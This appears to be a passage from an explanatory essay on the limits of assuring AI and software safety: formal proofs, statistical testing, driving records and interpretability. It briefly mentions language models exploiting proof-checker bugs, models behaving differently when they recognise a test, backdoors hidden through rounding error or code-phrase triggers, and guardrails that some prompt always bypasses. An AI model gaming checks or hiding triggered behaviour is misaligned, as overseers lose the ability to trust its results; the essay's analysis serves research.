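4. The proof checker is correct, and so is the rest of the trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted.

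A proof does not establish its own assumptions, and any of them can be false even when every step is valid.

### Whether the specification captures the harm

The compression program lean-zip is a good test of this, because someone tried hard to break it. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data.

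*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program verified in Lean. Claude tested the program with standard fuzzing tools, using a copy without the theorems and documentation so that it would not give up early on seeing that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found no memory fault in the verified code. This is strong evidence that the proofs had eliminated memory faults there, a kind of bug that has affected compression software for decades.

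The fuzzers did make lean-zip crash. They produced a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gave the size of the compressed data as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The standard unzip program avoids this by first checking the header against the actual size of the file. The agents had proved nothing about the part of lean-zip that reads headers, so the crash did not contradict any theorem. The blog post compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages.

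The round-trip theorem has another gap, because two functions that only copied the data would satisfy it without compressing anything. Ruling that out requires a theorem about the compressed file as well. OpenNET reports that Claude proved one in the Anthropic study, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published definition of the format.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that AI does much of the proving, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Keles (2026) suggests in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program they have proved. The same wording would suit the ACAS Xu networks, since the proofs about them cover only selected properties. Even listing the properties that matter is much harder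 for an AI system that acts in the open world.

### Whether the model of the environment is accurate

The Safety Net for turns comes from a table that assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots. The standards for the real system allow speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. For an airliner at that speed, the perfect match between the Safety Net and its table would be no reason to trust the advice. The published system is only a proof of concept, and the full input space is up to 10,000 times larger.

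More proving would not fix this, because people have to measure how fast aircraft fly or how strong the gusts are around a drone, and those measurements have the usual limits of experiment. For example, a wind limit based on one summer's readings may not hold in winter.

The same applies when the model describes other software. In another part of the Anthropic study, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a mathematical model of CPython, the program most people use to run Python code. The researchers tested the model's accuracy separately, by running more than 1.7 million random programs and comparing the results with CPython's. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and OpenNET reports that the remaining differences were known edge cases. The proof makes it certain that the interpreter follows the model, but the evidence that the model matches real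 Python comes from those tests.

### Whether the proved program is the one running

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, the numbers this format can represent near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again.

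This is enough to make a proved property false. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, for x from 1 to 2.

In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is always at least 1. But in 32-bit arithmetic, x disappears in the first addition, so y is 0 for every input in the range.

The problem also occurs in realistic networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for images so close to the boundary between two labels that rounding decided which label an image classifier gave. They found misclassified images in regions where a supposedly complete verifier had declared the network robust. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues used similar rounding effects to hide a backdoor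 in a network that a verifier declared robust. The backdoor changed the network's answer when a certain pattern appeared in the image.

Accidental rounding errors usually matter only when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin, such as when the correct label barely beats another. A verifier can include the worst possible rounding error in its bounds, but it then has to allow for every order in which the hardware might add the numbers. This makes the bounds looser and leaves more properties unproved. Deliberate sabotage is more worrying because an attacker can choose weights that make the rounding errors very large.

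Proofs about ordinary software have similar gaps. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from CPython into Lean, line by line, and prove theorems about the copies. Lean's integers can be as large as memory allows, while C's 64-bit unsigned integers wrap round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the copies had to imitate the wrapping. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. The theorems apply to real Python only where the copies match it, but the work still produced 418 bug reports.

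Another approach is to prove theorems about the compiled program itself rather than a copy, as Anthropic and Theorem did. The proof then does not have to assume that the compiler is correct, which is useful because compilers have many bugs. However, the programs in that study were compiled for RISC-V processors, and most servers and laptops use other kinds. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but far more common. In some of the libraries Anthropic studied, Claude also had to fix bugs before the proof would succeed, so the theorem does not apply to the old version, which a company may still be running.

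### Whether the trusted base is correct

The most serious bug the fuzzers found in the lean-zip experiment was in Lean itself. Every compiled Lean program relies on a runtime, C++ code that manages memory among other things. When a program asked for an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit computer cannot store a size of 2⁶⁴ or more, so the count starts again from zero. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program would then try to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this, and the data could overwrite whatever was next in memory.

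This bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time. It allowed a running program to do something that the function in lean-zip's theorems could not. It did not make any of the theorems false, since they are about mathematical functions, which have no memory to overflow.

An error in the proof checker would be worse, because it could let someone prove a false statement. People reduce this risk by keeping the checker's kernel small and by writing several kernels independently. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Keles reports that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model has exploited a bug in the kernel. This concern is reasonable when an AI system tries millions of proof steps and keeps whatever the checker accepts.

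### Two older objections to program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs of programs would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody does this for them. The paper also argued that real programs keep changing, that small changes to them can have large effects, and that their specifications are themselves complicated.

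The paper was controversial and still is. In *a polemical overreach*, Lipton (2019) recalls that someone advised the editor of a collection of classic papers to leave it out because its polemic went too far. Its point about readers is somewhat weaker now. Nobody will read 180 million lines of Rocq, but the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to. Constant changes to software are also less of an obstacle if an AI system can redo a proof in days. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) notes that AI has made proofs easier to produce but also more necessary, because programmers no longer fully understand the code that AI agents write for them.

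The point about specifications has held up better. A kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people needed, so someone has to read the definitions. As Keles observes, well-known verified systems such as CompCert earned trust partly because other researchers reviewed and built on them, which is the social process De Millo and colleagues had in mind. A new AI-generated proof for one company's software has not had that scrutiny.

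The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). An algorithm is an abstract object, so we can prove theorems about it. A running program is a physical process in a machine, and we can learn only by observation whether the machine behaves as the axioms require. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is impossible, even in theory.

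Fetzer was right that no theorem can guarantee the behaviour of a physical machine, and the overflow in Lean's runtime shows that software beneath the proof can also stop a theorem from holding for the program that runs. But a proof still leaves much less to check. Once a program is proved never to crash on any input, what remains is whether the processor carries out its instructions as the manual describes, along with a few similar questions. Every other program on the same processor depends on the same answer, so there is far more experience to draw on.

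A proof also makes it easier to list what remains unproved. SP1 is a system that lets people confirm that a program ran correctly without running it again. According to an Ethereum Foundation note, one verification project proved that any record that passes SP1's checks corresponds to a correct execution of the recorded instruction, but did not prove that every correct execution passes. The foundation argues that even a limited theorem helps, because security reviewers can concentrate on what it leaves out.

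A proof does not automatically come with such a list, however. The lean-zip theorems do not refer to the runtime or the unverified header reader. The fuzzers found both problems because they ran the actual program on a real machine, which tests the compiler, runtime and processor together, but only on the inputs tried.

### What undecidability rules out

Some people doubt that proof can ever work for AI because of theorems about the limits of proof. The most relevant is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

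Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever outputs "climb". For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q, discards its output and then outputs "climb". The new program outputs "climb" exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no such checker exists.

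Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that answers correctly for all programs. It still allows proofs about particular programs, such as Hoare's for division, and sound verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". Engineers can also write programs that are easy to verify, such as the few lines that check the drone's moves.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a network of the kind that ACAS Xu uses. The network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so an algorithm that tried them all would eventually give the right answer. In practice, the obstacle is the time this takes. An AI agent that runs in a loop, writes files and starts other programs is closer to the general programs that the theorem covers. If its memory is limited, it has finitely many possible states, but so many that this is little help.

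In May 2026, Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a related result about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from producing malware, for example. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which show that any consistent set of axioms of a suitable kind, if it is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable, and that adding those statements as axioms leaves others. Similarly, according to NIST's June statement on the paper, some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails, and if developers add a guardrail against that prompt, another will get past the new set.

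If this is right, no company can claim that a fixed set of guardrails makes a general-purpose chatbot safe against every possible prompt. Prompts that defeat the guardrails may still be hard to find, and the proof gives no method for finding them. Vassilev therefore recommends making attacks take more effort than they are worth. Developers would constantly search for new attacks, update the guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

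The result cannot apply to every system. A program that answers every prompt with the same harmless sentence has no dangerous prompts, so the argument must depend on the system doing a wide range of useful things with open-ended language. Real systems also limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a list of all the harmful ones would be a finite guardrail that works. Vassilev's advice is still sensible because that list would be too long for anyone to compile, even though such a guardrail is logically possible.

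Despite both theorems, people can still prove properties of the software around an AI system. Suppose an agent must never send an email without a person's approval. Engineers could give the mail server's password only to a short program that asks the person first, and prove that the program never leaks the password or sends an unapproved message. The proof would treat the agent's output as arbitrary, as the drone's proof treats u, so it would hold whatever the agent tried to do, even after a prompt that defeats every guardrail.

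## Testing and the failure rates it can rule out

When nobody can write the specification, or a network is too large to verify, people test it instead. If nothing goes wrong, they conclude that failures are rare. A simple formula gives the highest failure rate still plausible after tests that find no failures. The formula rests on several assumptions that often don't hold for learned systems.

### The 3/n bound

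Suppose a network fails on each use with probability p, independently of its other uses. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of passing all 10,000 tests is less than 0.005 per cent, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If p is 0.01 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent, so a clean result is only weak evidence against that rate.

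Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate p if the probability of n clean tests at that rate, (1 − p)ⁿ, is below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After n clean tests, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03 per cent. A chatbot used a billion times a day could still fail up to 300,000 times a day at that rate. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

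Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" in a bound means that if the true failure rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This is easily confused with a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before testing.

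A test that finds a few failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. With one failure in n tests the bound is about 4.7/n, and with three it is about 7.8/n. But a single failure refutes the claim that the network never fails. Tests without a failure cannot prove that claim unless they cover every possible input, because their bound, 3/n, never reaches zero. Ten thousand tests without a failure support only a claim about the rate of failures that the testers would have noticed, on inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

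### One failure in a billion hours

For systems such as aircraft controls, engineers have traditionally required a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a flight of 1 to 10 hours. By the 3/n bound, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

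Extrapolating from how fast a program improves as programmers fix its bugs saves very little testing time, because each remaining bug is rarer than the last and takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as the programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

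Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A record without failures predicts little about future failures. If someone initially considers all failure rates equally likely and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of a thousand more is only one half.

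Official standards do not fully reflect the limits of statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. Yet another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

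### What earlier evidence can add

Cars are a more hopeful case, because human drivers set a lower standard. The RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than the average driver, a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

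This calculation leaves out what engineers knew before the first mile. A Bayesian calculation includes it by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating those probabilities as results come in. Nobody can justify a precise probability for every rate, so Zhao and colleagues require only a statement such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". They then calculate with the most pessimistic set of probabilities that fits the statement. If the car has had no failures, that set gives a 90 per cent probability that the car is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver and a 10 per cent probability that it is slightly worse than one.

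With that starting point, reaching 95 per cent confidence that the car is no worse than a human takes about 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the initial confidence is 50 per cent, the requirement is 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's. At 10 per cent, it rises to 476 million. Someone who is already 95 per cent confident needs no miles, so the result depends on how well the initial confidence is justified.

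Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the probability, before testing, that a system has no safety faults partly on how often engineers were right when they verified similar systems as fault-free. A proof can raise this probability and so reduce the amount of testing needed, for example if it covers a simple subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop.

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) shows how much a small doubt about certification matters. In its example, a certification process gets 90 per cent of new airliner models right, and these have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight. The other 10 per cent have an accident probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a newly certified model then faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³, ten thousand times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the certification was wrong.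 If a backup argument based on other evidence guaranteed that even the bad models were no worse than 10⁻⁴, the passenger's risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵. Years of flights without surprises would lower it further.

### Waymo's driving record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven enough miles to support some claims from field data alone. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around five US cities. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most.

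| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the standard exact Poisson method, with the human rate treated as exactly known. The first interval is wide because it depends on only three crashes, but even its lower end is a large reduction.

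More miles have also narrowed the uncertainty about particular kinds of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. At 271 million miles the reduction is still 96 per cent, with 15 crashes against an expected 404, and the interval calculated by the same method is now 94 to 98 per cent.

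Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it still has too few miles for one. Its total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths. RAND also uses a national average that includes motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

These intervals account only for chance, not for other problems with the human figures. US regulators estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700. Waymo would still have fewer than expected, but the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

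The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, has independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles up to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68 per cent, although Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers' in Austin, where there was little data. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

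Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars have been safer than average human drivers on these streets. It is weaker evidence about the next software release because it pools miles from many releases. Waymo relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

### Tests that are not independent

In the 3/n bound, n is the number of independent trials, which may be much smaller than the number of tests. Suppose testers write 100 question templates and insert 100 different names into each, making 10,000 questions. If the model's success depends only on the template, they have run only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

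The same problem arises in driving, where a car's safety monitor may assess the same pedestrian many times in a few seconds. If it gets the first decision right, it will probably get the next one right too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat such decisions as at best approximately independent.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when assessors doubt that successive miles are independent, their confidence that a car meets the required failure rate can eventually approach certainty even if the car has sometimes failed. The failures can even help. A likely reason is that an unbroken clean record might be one lucky result repeated many times, whereas a failure followed by successes shows that the results vary.

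### Distribution shift

The bound also assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If the distributions differ but no input is more than w times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. With w = 10, the bound after 10,000 tests without a failure rises from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent. If some inputs occur in use but could never have occurred in the tests, there is no finite w and the tests give no bound.

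Suppose a network always misreads road signs half covered by snow, and that 1 test photograph in 100,000 shows such a sign. Ten thousand tests have a 90 per cent chance of including no such signs. In a northern city where 1 photograph in 50 shows one, the network will misread 2 per cent of the photographs, about 70 times the highest rate that the tests seemed to allow. Waymo's crash data cannot show how its cars would perform in such a city, because none of its five areas gets much snow.

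Tests that cover the full range of each input can still leave out factors that affect the outcome. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* describes a model that predicts a diabetic patient's response to insulin. Testers could try every possible reading of glucose and insulin and still miss the effects of meals, exercise and hormones, which the readings reflect only indirectly. *Science of Safe AI* raises a similar concern about medicine generally, where each new patient may be unlike the people in the training data.

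Testers cannot sample the questions a chatbot will be asked next year, because people find new uses for it after release. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Retraining changes the network itself, so strictly the count of failure-free tests should restart from zero.

One practical response is to release a system in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues that starts with a small fleet of cars, where each period of safe operation justifies somewhat more exposure in the next. The early evidence then comes from real use, and fewer people are at risk if the initial confidence was misplaced.

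### Failures that nobody notices

A test counts as clean if the testers saw no failure, but they may have missed one. If they notice only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). Testers who catch one failure in ten can conclude from 10,000 clean tests only that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. The tests give no information about kinds of failure that the testers would never recognise.

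Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether an output is correct can take much longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle to testing language models, because a misleading medical answer may look just like a good one to anyone who isn't a doctor. Even counting car crashes requires judgement. The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 reported crashes on public roads and judged that only 22 per cent were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police.

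Some failures can be identified only by knowing what would otherwise have happened. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that an assessor has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so the answer depends on the simulation being right.

Salako and Muhammad also examine records that show when a monitor failed but not whether the failure was an unnecessary stop or a missed hazard. A monitor that is good at avoiding one may be bad at avoiding the other. They show that even pessimistic assumptions about the missing details can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions about reliability.

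### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail rather than drawing them at random. If even one prompt makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, someone may find and publish it, and that prompt will then be far more common in use than it was in testing. Safety against attackers depends on how hard such a prompt is to find, and a failure rate on ordinary questions is poor evidence of that.

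Even an attacker with no skill can exploit a low failure rate by trying many times. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.03 per cent. At that rate, someone who makes 10,000 random attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

Developers therefore also run tests in which people or programs deliberately search for failures. These tests find far more failures than random sampling does, but the 3/n bound does not apply to them, because the searchers choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures. An unsuccessful search shows mainly that those searchers found nothing with the methods and time they had. *Science of Safe AI* warns that the methods are often narrow. Attacks on image classifiers usually make tiny changes to pixel values, although real cameras must also work in rain and fog, and many attacks on language models still rely on prompts that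 people wrote by hand.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers may be able to predict failures in ordinary use that are too rare to appear in testing. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce a thousand harmless answers and then a dangerous one. An ordinary test records only the answer the model produced that time. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measured the probability that each test question would produce the unwanted behaviour. For a particular piece of text, testers can calculate this by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token, even if the text is too unlikely to turn up in sampling.

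As the number of questions grows, the worst one tends to become more dangerous, and the method is meant to predict how quickly. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, suggests that if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score increases. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to much larger numbers of questions.

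Suppose the worst of 1,000 test questions has a probability p of 1 in 22,000 of producing a dangerous answer, so −ln p is about 10. Suppose also that the fitted line shows −ln p halving each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 questions would then have a chance of about 1 in 150, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 12, and the worst of a million more than 1 in 4. Someone who asked each of the original 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answer.

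In experiments, the forecasts were often accurate for up to about a thousand times as many questions as the test contained. This improves on counting failures, but a developer who tested 10,000 questions could still forecast only up to about 10 million, which is 1% of one day's use for a chatbot used a billion times a day.

Estimating the probability of failures too rare to appear in the test requires extra assumptions. The testers must know which behaviour to look for and be able to measure its probability, and future questions must come from the same distribution as the test questions. The pattern in the ten highest scores must also continue among questions far more extreme than any in the test, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reveal that pattern. If a model misbehaves only when a question contains a certain code phrase, and no test question contains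 it, a line through the ten highest scores will not predict what happens when somebody uses the phrase.

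## Ablation and patching: what an intervention shows about a mechanism

To predict what a network will do on untested inputs, researchers try to find out how it produces its outputs. They change a value inside the network, let the rest of the calculation run as usual and compare the new output with the old one. They change nothing else, so any difference in the output must come from that change. It is harder to tell what the difference shows about how the network works without the change.

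### Three ways to intervene

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in them. Attention heads make some of these additions, moving information from one token's list to another's. Blocks of neurons called MLPs make the rest, working on each token separately. Any number the model computes along the way is called an activation.

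Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Replacing it with zero can do more damage than intended. Suppose a head's output a is always about 5, and a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 4). Setting a to 0 switches the neuron off, even though a constant 5 carried no information about the text. Mean ablation avoids this by using the head's average output over a set of reference texts. It removes only what varies among those texts, so the choice of texts determines what it removes.

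Activation patching takes the replacement from another run. For example, take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is":

1. Run the model on the prompt about Italy and save its activations.
2. Run it on the prompt about France, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
3. Let all the later layers recompute.
4. Measure how far the score for "Rome" has risen relative to the score for "Paris".

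If the score rises most of the way to its value on the Italian prompt, the component's output contains something that differs between the two countries, and later layers respond to it.

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's activations as it runs. Researchers often make the vector by averaging the activations over texts about a concept and subtracting the average over other texts. They also choose the vector's size, and a large vector can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

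### Necessary, sufficient or merely informative

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour while the other candidates are switched off. It carries information about the behaviour if someone can read the answer from its activations, even if no later part of the network uses them.

These properties don't always occur together, even in a tiny network. Suppose two components have outputs a = b = 1, and the network's output y is either the larger or the smaller of the two.

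| Intervention | y = max(a, b) | y = min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, either component is sufficient to supply the 1, so ablating only one changes nothing. Someone who ablated one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In the second network, both components are necessary.

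If we add a component c that always copies a, but that no later part of the network uses, ablating c leaves y at 1. Ablating a in the first network also leaves y at 1, so single ablations cannot distinguish a component that the network uses from one that it does not. Ablating pairs can, since ablating a and b together changes y, while ablating b and c together does not. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each extra component, and 26 components already have about 67 million.

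### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examined GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object.

The model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

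Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's signal only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the output. The replacement signals came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Patching three heads in the last few layers greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads, which they called Name Movers, mostly attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

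Next they looked for heads that influence where the Name Movers attend. They found four, the S-Inhibition heads, which reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name (S stands for subject). These depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Two other heads make the right answer less likely, and it is unclear why. The full circuit has 26 heads.

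To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit alone achieved 87 per cent of the original difference. This measure is called faithfulness. They left the MLPs in place, and the model could not do the task without those after the first layer, so the circuit would not have been a complete explanation even with a perfect score.

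### Backup heads and missing parts

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over. The researchers selected the eight with the most influence after the ablation, named them Backup Name Movers and included them in the circuit. They suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

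A backup component that becomes active only after an ablation is harder to detect than the redundancy in max(a, b), where both components are always active. It is better modeled by y = a + b, where b is computed as 1 − a. When a = 1, b is 0 and seems to do nothing. Ablating a by setting it to 0 raises b to 1, so the experiment changes the mechanism being studied while y stays the same.

A faithful circuit can therefore omit parts that the model uses or could use. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If the circuit is complete, the results should stay close whichever heads are removed. They did for random selections and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst selections found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without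 the backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so the faithfulness score could not have shown that those heads were missing.

The score can also be higher for the worse of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic search methods had found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, a standard faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. They argue that replacing the signals from outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well by working well with those artificial inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96. They selected cases where the error was persistent, so this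 result supports their explanation but does not show how often it applies. Their test of which circuit was better also used replaced signals, so it is not an independent measure of the model's real mechanism.

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching every component of a large model separately takes a lot of computation, because each component needs its own run. Researchers often use attribution patching instead, which calculates in one backward pass how steeply the output changes with each activation, then multiplies that slope by the size of the proposed change. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. For y = max(a, b) with a = 2 and b = 1, the slope with respect to a is 1, so the method predicts that replacing a with 0 will lower y by 2. The true fall is 1, because y stops falling once a drops below b. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026)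 traced most of the error to such changes in slope later in the network, and its correction reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on a model with 8 billion parameters.

The other problem is deciding what to intervene on. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts a list of activations h into a longer list z, in which almost all entries are 0 for any given text, and then rebuilds h from z. Each entry of z is called a feature. As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, training usually minimises

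‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z).

The matrix D holds one direction for each feature, and b is a constant. The first term measures the error in rebuilding h, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it most, so a feature that responds to Houston, cowboys and the Alamo might get the label "Texas". The formula has no term that rewards finding the units the model itself uses.

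### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's circuit tracing uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute from their inputs rather than the inputs themselves. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how substituting the transcoder's features for the MLPs gives a replacement model with parts that are easier to interpret. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident.

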